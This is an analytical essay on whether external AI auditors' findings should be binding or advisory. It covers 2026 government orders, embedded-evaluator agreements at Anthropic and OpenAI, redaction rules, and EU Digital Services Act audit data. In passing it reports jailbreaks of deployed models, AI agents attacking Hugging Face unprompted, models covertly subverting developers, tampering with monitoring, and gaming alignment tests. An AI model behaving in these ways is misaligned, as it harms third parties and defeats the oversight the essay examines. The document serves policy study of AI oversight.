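# Binding and Advisory Decisions by External Auditors of AI Systems

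## What external AI auditors produce and what force it can have

External auditors of artificial intelligence are people and organisations outside an AI company that assess its models or safety practices. They include government institutes, commercial firms and non-profit laboratories that test models for dangerous abilities. An advisory output is a finding or recommendation that the developer may lawfully decline to follow. A binding output is a decision that the developer must obey unless a body with the authority to overturn it does so. Developers of the most capable models mostly submit to outside testing voluntarily, under contracts they negotiate themselves, so most findings about those models are still advisory.

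Suppose an auditor concludes, a week before a model's release, that its safeguards are inadequate because testers can get past them and obtain help with cyberattacks. If the conclusion is advice, the developer can repair the safeguards and ask for a retest, postpone the launch, or keep to the schedule because its own staff read the evidence differently. The auditor can argue for its conclusion, and perhaps publish it if the contract allows, but the launch goes ahead as planned unless someone inside the company stops it. If the conclusion is an order, the developer cannot launch the model. It can still dispute the auditor's conclusion, but the model stays unreleased in the meantime, and a week may not be enough to resolve the dispute.

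Two events in 2026 resemble these outcomes, though neither fits exactly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. The advice plainly had some effect, since OpenAI then updated its safety system several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version held up. In its published description of the model, OpenAI called the safeguards its strongest to date.

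The other event ended in an order. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called US officials on a Thursday night to share a report on how it had jailbroken parts of Mythos, the model behind Anthropic's newly launched Fable. At least five other companies also called officials, and by Friday night the model was off. The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order, an export control directive issued on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, that required Anthropic to suspend access to both models. Anthropic complied and protested publicly. Amazon's report had no legal force, and it led to an order only because the officials who received it had export control powers.

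### Who audits, and what they examine

Writers on auditing define "external" differently. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, reserve it for auditors the audited organisation hires, and use "third-party" for those it does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, similarly distinguish outsiders the developer selects or pays from those independent of it. In the broader usage, an external auditor is anyone outside the developer.

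The force of an external audit depends partly on who commissions it. An auditor hired by a developer normally has only the powers its contract grants, while a regulator can use powers granted by statute. Governments can also give legal effect to private auditors' work. In the EU, for example, member states designate organizations called notified bodies to certify products. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes recent proposals for AI, including audits of particular uses, independent verification organizations that would certify models, evaluators embedded inside AI companies, and a government body that would approve systems before release.

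Few organizations evaluate the most capable models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private evaluators, and the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the public ones. It reports that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, and often only days, on contract terms that outsiders seldom see. Bodies other than a company's management can also commission audits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in the company's governance, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, though it had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

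An auditor may examine a model, for instance to see whether it can write working exploit code. It may examine the safeguards around the model, as the UK institute did with GPT-5.5. Or it may examine the company, for instance to see whether staff followed the company's own safety policy before a launch. The choice matters because a finding can support an order only if it shows that a standard was not met. A written safety policy provides such a standard, but if an auditor finds that a model can write exploit code, someone still has to decide how much of that ability is too much. Existing regulation gives little help here because, as Brundage and colleagues note, it generally requires companies to have a safety policy without specifying much about what the policy must contain.

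### From test result to order

The same testing can yield different products. For the model a week from release, the test result is the number of requests on which testers defeated the safeguards and the hours it took. The auditor's opinion is a judgement based on that result, in this case that the safeguards are inadequate. A recommendation proposes a remedy, such as rebuilding a filter and testing again before launch. A certificate states that the model or the company meets a named standard, and here the auditor would withhold it. A referral is a report to an authority that can issue an order. An order sets out what the developer must do, and only someone with legal or contractual power over the developer can give one.

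These products can have more or less force depending on the rules around them. From weakest to strongest, the main degrees are these:

| Degree of force | What follows an adverse finding |
|---|---|
| Private advice | The developer learns of the finding and decides what to do |
| Published finding | Customers, investors and officials learn of it too, but the developer still decides |
| Comply or explain | The developer must carry out the recommendation or give reasons for not doing so |
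| Referral | An authority receives the finding and may issue its own order |
| Certificate required for sale | The developer may not sell the product until an auditor certifies it |
| Provisional order | The developer must obey at once, but the order lapses unless someone confirms it within a set time |
| Final order | The developer must obey unless a court or other reviewing body overturns the order |

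The ranking is by legal force, which may not match practical pressure. A company may lose more customers over a published finding than over a referral that an authority never takes up. Comply-or-explain duties and referrals are also hard to rank against each other, because a duty to give reasons is certain but mild, while a referral may lead to a shutdown or to nothing.

### Three questions inside the word "binding"

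People who ask whether an audit should be binding are usually asking whether the developer must comply, when that duty begins, and who has to act to change the result.

In the ordinary legal sense, a decision is "binding" if the developer has a duty to obey it, but this duty comes in degrees. Under a comply-or-explain rule, the developer must either follow the auditor's decision or give reasons for not following it. A company that gives its reasons and releases the model anyway has therefore complied with the rule.

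When an order takes effect is a separate question from how binding it is. Suppose the auditor in the opening case issues a final order, the developer appeals, and the law suspends the order during the appeal (a "stay"). If the appeal takes thirty days, the model is released on the planned day and is in use for more than three weeks before the appeal is decided. The developer would have to obey the order if it lost, but a provisional order, though formally weaker, would have stopped the launch.

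Who must act also varies. A decision is default-effective when it takes effect without further approval and stays in force until someone acts to stop it. The June directive against Anthropic took effect this way, and the company had to seek a change while its models were off. With advice, the people who want the model stopped must act. If a product needs a certificate before it can be sold, the developer must act even before the auditor has made any finding, so a slow auditor keeps the product off the market as effectively as one who has found a fault.

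A consequence can also take effect automatically without binding the company. Stein and colleagues advise AI companies to commit, before an audit, to specific actions for specific results on a quantified scale. A company could commit to a pause that starts as soon as the result arrives, but without a law or contract behind the commitment, it could also go back on it. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to drop a grade, or carry a warning flag, when a model or its safety configuration changes materially. The certificate can then lose its standing before anyone has completed a review, but the developer may keep running the changed model unless a law or a customer's contract requires a valid certificate.

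### The audit that changes nothing

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) draws on other fields to consider what should follow an AI audit. It compares thirteen audit schemes, from nursing home inspections to organic food labelling, on five features: how the scheme picks its targets and scope, how independent the auditors are, what access and protections they have, what professional standards apply to them, and what happens after the audit.

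They argued that an outside audit may be functionally indistinguishable from the company assessing itself if the company picks and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor may look at, and if little happens after the audit.

The argument depends on all of those conditions together, so it does not show that advisory audits are worthless. An auditor whom a regulator picks and pays, and who has full access to the company's records, could uncover a good deal even if the company were free to ignore the findings. The argument also does not show that making findings binding would fix an audit whose auditor the company had chosen. Legal force might make that situation worse by giving official weight to a friendly auditor's approval.

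Their comparison is also least informative about whether an auditor can compel changes or only suggest them. One column of the table records whether an auditor can make "recommendations or changes", so both powers get the same tick. Twelve of the thirteen schemes have that tick. Only four require the auditor's findings to be made public in some form.

Raji and colleagues deal mostly with disclosure when they discuss what should happen after an audit, and the evidence they collected is mixed. One study found that publishing food inspection results made businesses comply better, while others found similar schemes ineffective. The share price of the drug company SuperGen plummeted after the US Food and Drug Administration revealed that the company had overstated the safety and efficacy of a cancer drug. Raji and colleagues favoured a register of audit reports, open at least in summary, partly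 because companies could otherwise control what outsiders learned. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, for example, made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read its audit. Raji and colleagues also wanted audits to be repeated. Only repeated audits revealed that Facebook's job and housing advertisements still discriminated after the company had said they no longer would, and a single audit would have missed this whatever its legal force.

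### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

The most detailed recent design for AI auditing comes from Brundage and colleagues, a large group from evaluators, universities and policy institutes. They want independent auditors with deep access to non-public information to verify companies' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. They also want audits to cover the whole company, because an accurate audit of a well-guarded flagship model can miss a riskier internal one.

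The design centres on four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks; queries to several versions of a model, plus some internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
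| 2, moderate | Months; partial view of the system's workings, internal documents, staff interviews | Faults in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any area of concern | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

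Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and the two highest levels might become possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

An assurance level indicates how far a sceptic can rely on a conclusion but not what must happen next, and on that the proposal is fairly modest. The auditor's report should recommend remedies. The board and relevant executives should receive it in full, as should regulators in some cases, and outsiders should get a summary. Companies may fix problems before publication. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable inference, and unresolved disputes should go to a process such as arbitration that does not hold up the audit. At level 3 the auditor gains authority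 to examine any system, process or decision, but none of the paper's eight design principles or eight recommendations gives an auditor the power to stop a release. The proposal also includes an oversight body to discipline auditors, with the power to revoke their credentials, modelled on the board that supervises financial auditors of US public companies.

Pressure on developers would come from elsewhere. Governments could refuse to buy unaudited systems, and insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. The paper also discusses a law that would require audits, without recommending a particular version. Even such a law would require a company to undergo an audit but not to do what the auditor says.

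The assurance a decision needs may not simply rise with the strength of its consequence. On the facts alone, a certificate that lets a product on to the market seems to need more assurance than an order that keeps one off. Three weeks of testing that finds no problems is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a better tester might find what this one missed, whereas a working jailbreak found in the same three weeks is solid evidence of a vulnerability.

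A short test cannot settle whether the hole is bad enough to justify the order, and Anthropic's defence in June rested on this question. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 and that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower ones. It had aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful ones by monitoring. The company and the officials could have agreed about everything Amazon's testers did and still disagreed about whether it justified pulling the model.

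## Advisory findings under AI companies' agreements with evaluators

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, with continuing access to staff and systems. The agreements describe in some detail what these embedded evaluators may see and publish, but they leave decisions about training and release to the companies. An adverse finding therefore changes a launch only if it persuades a manager, a director or an official who reads the published version.

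The push for these agreements followed an incident in the summer, when AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued that every developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, and proposed embedded evaluators as the first remedy.

### Anthropic's commitment and its later terms

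In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, whether or not competitors did the same. The evaluators would check that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models act as their developers intend. Amodei wanted them to examine the training process as well as finished models. This could give them more influence, because the company can fix a fault fairly easily if they report it during training, whereas evaluators who find one a week before launch would have to ask for a postponement.

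Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own staff. Embedded evaluators from a non-profit have similar access, but they are not backed by an agency that can give the company orders, as bank supervisors are.

The terms for publishing evaluators' findings took longer to settle. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working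 at another at the same time.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

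Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the main terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions if it does not reveal the withheld information.

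Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic would be unable to silence its evaluators. That is fair for METR's conclusions, but Anthropic keeps more control over the evidence, and sceptics can more easily dismiss conclusions published without it.

METR is also in the highest of the three tiers that Anthropic is developing for evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. The third tier adds the employee-like access. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, is in the first tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, so Anthropic could keep its report from the public. Anthropic has said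 it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially, but it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

### The White House Accord

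Between Amodei's essay and the October update, the US government drew more of the industry into a looser arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, the accord has four layers. A company runs internal controls on its models, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports of the internal and external auditors.

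Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance.

The board committee is the part of the accord that most directly affects what happens to a finding. One of its tasks, according to the accord's text as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, is to "ensure any issues identified are remediated". Taken literally, this is stricter than comply or explain, because the committee could not simply give reasons for leaving an issue alone. But the committee would presumably also decide what counts as an issue and whether a remedy is good enough. The National Law Review points out that the accord does not prescribe what the committee must do when an auditor identifies a serious problem.

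Unlike an auditor, directors can overrule managers. Reporting a finding to the committee therefore puts it before people who can postpone a launch, even if they are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

The accord leaves almost everything else to the signatories. It has no rules on an auditor's qualifications, independence or methods, and it does not require anyone to publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also does not create a common government-appointed auditor. A company could apparently comply by hiring a firm of its choice for a narrow review that only its directors read. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since proposed legislation that includes embedded evaluators.

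### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and linked them to its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the agreements plausibly satisfied the accord but did not satisfy the pledge of employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made in September. He still welcomed them because nobody had forced OpenAI to act.

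METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can examine intermediate versions of the model, records of its behaviour and the alerts that OpenAI's monitoring produced. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the monitoring itself. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

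Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Findings may lead to action sooner under this arrangement than under the others, because the people who read them can change the training run themselves. But outsiders will have little way of knowing which findings OpenAI's researchers set aside.

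The assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo has described how this will work in more detail than the other assessors have.

### How a finding leaves OpenAI under Apollo's terms

Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The agreement turns this into four claims for Apollo to test:

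- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and adversarial testing do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The scope is therefore fixed before the work begins. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. Even within that scope, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to conceal data just because they are unfavourable.

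Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal deployment and whether anyone could detect subversive reasoning. Each report will give Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. Listing those questions is useful because readers could otherwise assume that Apollo had assessed them and found no problems.

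Before publication, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But evidence can be both damaging and confidential. A training record that shows a model learning to hide its errors would probably also show how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would then have a permissible reason to withhold the record, whatever its motive. Apollo can explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

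A separate rule covers what Apollo learns from staff. It cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off during part of a training run. The remark would have to pass through several stages before the public could read about it:

1. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If the engineer is not on the approved list and approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.
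2. Apollo can look for confirmation in the monitoring records. If they show the gap, Apollo has established the finding independently and no longer needs the engineer's word.
3. If the records are missing, or fall outside the agreed models and periods, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation.
4. OpenAI can attest, in which case Apollo may publish the information, subject to redactions. It can also decline. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

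There is a decent reason for some rule of this kind, because engineers can be mistaken and an evaluator that publishes rumors will get things wrong. But an auditor could deal with unreliable testimony by labelling it as testimony. The attestation rule instead lets the company under examination decide whether an uncorroborated statement about it may appear at all, and this has the greatest effect on facts that nobody wrote down.

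### What the company can take out

Apollo's right to describe what is missing is fairly new. Before publishing its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, carried out a pilot review at OpenAI in the summer, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

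The terms agreed since then let readers know that something is missing, but do little to supply the missing evidence. They also lack the arbitration that Brundage and colleagues proposed for unresolved disputes. An evaluator who loses an argument about a redaction can object publicly but cannot say exactly what the disagreement was about.

None of the arrangements lets anyone outside the company stop training or a release. On other points they vary a good deal:

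| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Who may publish | What the company may remove | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | METR, within limits on access set by Anthropic | METR, without approval | Narrowly defined items, which METR may dispute in public | Anthropic and the public |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Confined to one chapter of a risk report | SecureBio, if Anthropic approves | Anything, since publication needs approval | Anthropic, and the public if it approves |
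| OpenAI and Apollo | Agreed claims, models and periods | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, including evidence | OpenAI and the public |
| OpenAI and METR | An agreed training run, within which METR sets priorities | METR, after redaction | Confidential information | OpenAI and the public |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce, after redaction | Confidential information | OpenAI and the public |
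| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Goodfire, after redaction | Confidential information | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |
| White House Accord | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company | An independent board committee |

The US government could still stop a release under other powers, as it did with Fable 5 in June.

### A disagreement about how fast Anthropic is moving

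METR and Anthropic disagreed in November 2026 about a question with consequences under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for the acceleration of AI research by AI. The concern is that if models speed up the development of their successors, safety work could fail to keep pace. Anthropic published a risk report in August with a section on this subject, and METR then studied the company's internal data for about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October.

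*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, one of two documents METR published on 5 November, estimates how much the company's AI R&D had sped up. Mowshowitz sets out the figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration.

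The other document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), applied this work to the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

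METR based its view on the benchmark trend, on interviews and staff surveys that were consistent with a doubling of the pace, and on being able to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It also had doubts, because self-reports are hard to interpret and the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks, which benchmarks measure best. METR's view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

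Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly by how much. Five days later, in an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The policy counts an expected speed-up as well as an observed one, and Anthropic relied on an expected one, citing future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed in current models.

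By mid-November, both organisations considered the acceleration serious enough to matter under the policy. But they seem to have differed about the evidence for it, since METR thought models from the summer might already have passed the threshold, while Anthropic based its statement on future models.

The order of events does not establish that METR's criticism made Anthropic change its position. On the day METR published, McCandlish said that Anthropic would release its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its own model documentation. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it separate reasons to disclose this kind of information. METR may have hastened the change, or the two organisations may have looked at much the same data and reached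 similar conclusions.

Anthropic alone decided when it had met the threshold. If METR was right about the July models, the company passed the threshold nearly four months before saying so, and no outsider could have forced it to do so earlier. A binding decision still would not have removed the whole delay. METR began receiving the data only in mid-August and needed weeks to understand them, so even an auditor with full power to enforce the policy could hardly have ruled before the autumn.

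Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it said the public now had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about.

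That defence is reasonable, but it applies to almost any good evidence about this risk, because the better a document explains why AI research is speeding up, the more useful it is to competitors. If an official had a right to see the full report, the evidence could reach someone with power without reaching competitors. Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena the full report.

### Why leave findings advisory?

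The most practical argument for keeping findings advisory is that a company might well hesitate to open its records to someone who could use them to halt a training run. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys and about fifteen interviews with key staff. METR called this access unprecedented. Anthropic had no legal duty to provide any of it and could redact whatever non-public information it wished from the resulting report.

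The events of 2026 support this only in part. They suggest that companies trade access for control over publication, which is different from control over consequences. No company offered the same access to an evaluator that could stop a release, so the two cases can't be compared. The terms of the trade also seem to change. Between early spring and October, METR's access at Anthropic grew while Anthropic's control over what METR could publish shrank. The Hugging Face incident and the political attention it brought probably contributed to that change.

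People may also be more candid with an adviser than with an inspector who could issue an order. Anthropic's researchers, for example, told METR about early signs that AI could soon contribute to important research without human help. But Apollo's approved list and attestation rule show that a company can restrict conversations even with an evaluator who has no power over it.

Advisory arrangements can also start sooner than binding ones. Anthropic made its commitment in September and had METR's team at work by mid-October. Most legislatures would have taken longer to define what an embedded evaluator is. An embedded evaluator can also take a tentative concern to an engineer and see it fixed the same week, without a hearing or appeal. OpenAI expanded its internal monitoring after an outside test in the summer of 2026, although the expansion was already under way during the test, as CNA reports.

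The argument that the science cannot yet support binding decisions is harder to answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worried that talk of auditing and verifying safety was premature. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and when a model scores well on alignment tests, it is hard to know whether training has taught it to game them. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. An order to stop training would need a threshold, and that range could easily span it.

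But Cotra's remedy was to publish more evidence, since nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Advisory findings help an immature science when other researchers can check them and argue about the method. They have no legal force, and if the company redacts the most informative parts, they have little scientific use either. The redaction rights in the present agreements should therefore concern anyone who defends advisory findings on this ground.

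### The company decides

The main objection is a version of Raji and colleagues' worry about audits that the company controls. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, can withhold some of the evidence and decide whether to act on the findings. Anthropic's terms for METR loosen the company's control over publication, but Anthropic still decides whether to act on what METR finds.

A dispute at OpenAI made the objection public. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety employees, who later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI announced its four agreements, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors got an employee's level of access. He called Altman's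 September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

NPR's account of the dispute, carried by Boise State Public Radio, does not give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, so the dismissals are not good evidence that the company punished anyone for working with auditors. The criticism of the programme does not depend on them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made much the same complaint from outside OpenAI. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

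OpenAI responded to the criticism in a statement to NPR, saying that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to talk to employees not yet on the approved list, and they had a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said separately that the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for testing key safety claims.

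The two sides want somewhat different things from an evaluator. An evaluator testing a claim OpenAI has already made, such as that training did not encourage subversion, may need only access built around that claim, and reading the whole company's messages would mostly waste time. Von Arx wanted evaluators to talk to employees because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. That matters for problems about which nobody has yet made a claim. The Hugging Face attack looks like such a problem, which is a reason to side with the critics on access even if one thinks evaluators should have no power to give orders.

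Even with more access, an evaluator would still be short of time. Suppose METR, on the best terms any evaluator now has, found inadequate safeguards at Anthropic a week before a launch. METR could warn the responsible staff at once, and Anthropic could not veto its public report. But Anthropic could first require redactions, and METR would need time to contest them or explain what they concealed. If that took more than a week, customers and officials would read the warning after the model was in use. METR had proposed that developers allow timely publication the day before Anthropic announced its terms.

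## Duties to answer an audit, and how often advice is followed

The published terms of the embedded evaluators' agreements do not require an AI company to reply to a warning. A "comply or explain" law can require the company to either follow the auditor's advice or give its reasons for refusing, without giving the auditor the power to issue orders. Once those reasons are in writing, a regulator or a journalist can question them.

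The measured evidence on duties to answer an audit comes from outside frontier AI. The closest case is the EU's audits of large online platforms, in which private auditors examine big technology companies every year and the companies must respond. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools but no response to them, which gives some idea of what happens without the duty. Meta's Oversight Board issues both binding and advisory decisions to Meta, though it isn't an auditor.

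### How the Digital Services Act makes platforms reply

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU have extra duties, including a duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year. The process then runs as follows:

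1. The auditor gives an opinion on each obligation, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative.
2. Where the opinion is anything less than positive, the auditor recommends a remedy and a time by which to carry it out.
3. The platform has one month to adopt an implementation report describing what it will do. If it refuses a recommendation, it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative measures.
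4. The platform sends both reports to the authorities and publishes them.

A "positive with comments" opinion means that the platform complied in all material respects but could do better. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), its auditor, EY, gave a negative opinion instead if a control had worked properly for less than 95% of the year, or if EY found or projected errors of more than 5%.

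A platform does not breach the DSA merely by refusing a recommendation, as long as it gives its reasons. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but only for breaches of the law's own obligations. A platform that rejects its auditor's advice therefore risks a fine if the Commission agrees with the auditor's reading of the law and takes action.

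### Two rounds of opinions

KPMG, one of the auditors, counted the opinions from the first two rounds in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The table uses those figures, with the 2024 percentages converted into numbers of services.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments overall | 1 | 1 |
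| Positive overall | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions are nearly useless for telling services apart, because a single negative finding makes the whole opinion negative. EY judged that Google's five audited services complied with 94% of their obligations in 2025, yet all five received a negative overall opinion. Google's complaint about this is reasonable.

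The opinions on single obligations are more informative. Negative ones fell by almost half. In 2024 auditors gave negative opinions to between 13% and 25% of services on the various rules about recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see, and in 2025 they gave none. The share of services with negative opinions on manipulative interface design fell from about 26% to 5%. But it rose from 15% to 43% for the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can challenge it.

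Some of the fall came from auditors who stopped giving opinions, so it may overstate how well advice works. KPMG reads the overall trend as steady improvement. Several audit firms follow guidance from their industry group, the European Contact Group, which tells them in many cases not to judge an obligation that the Commission is already investigating. The stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

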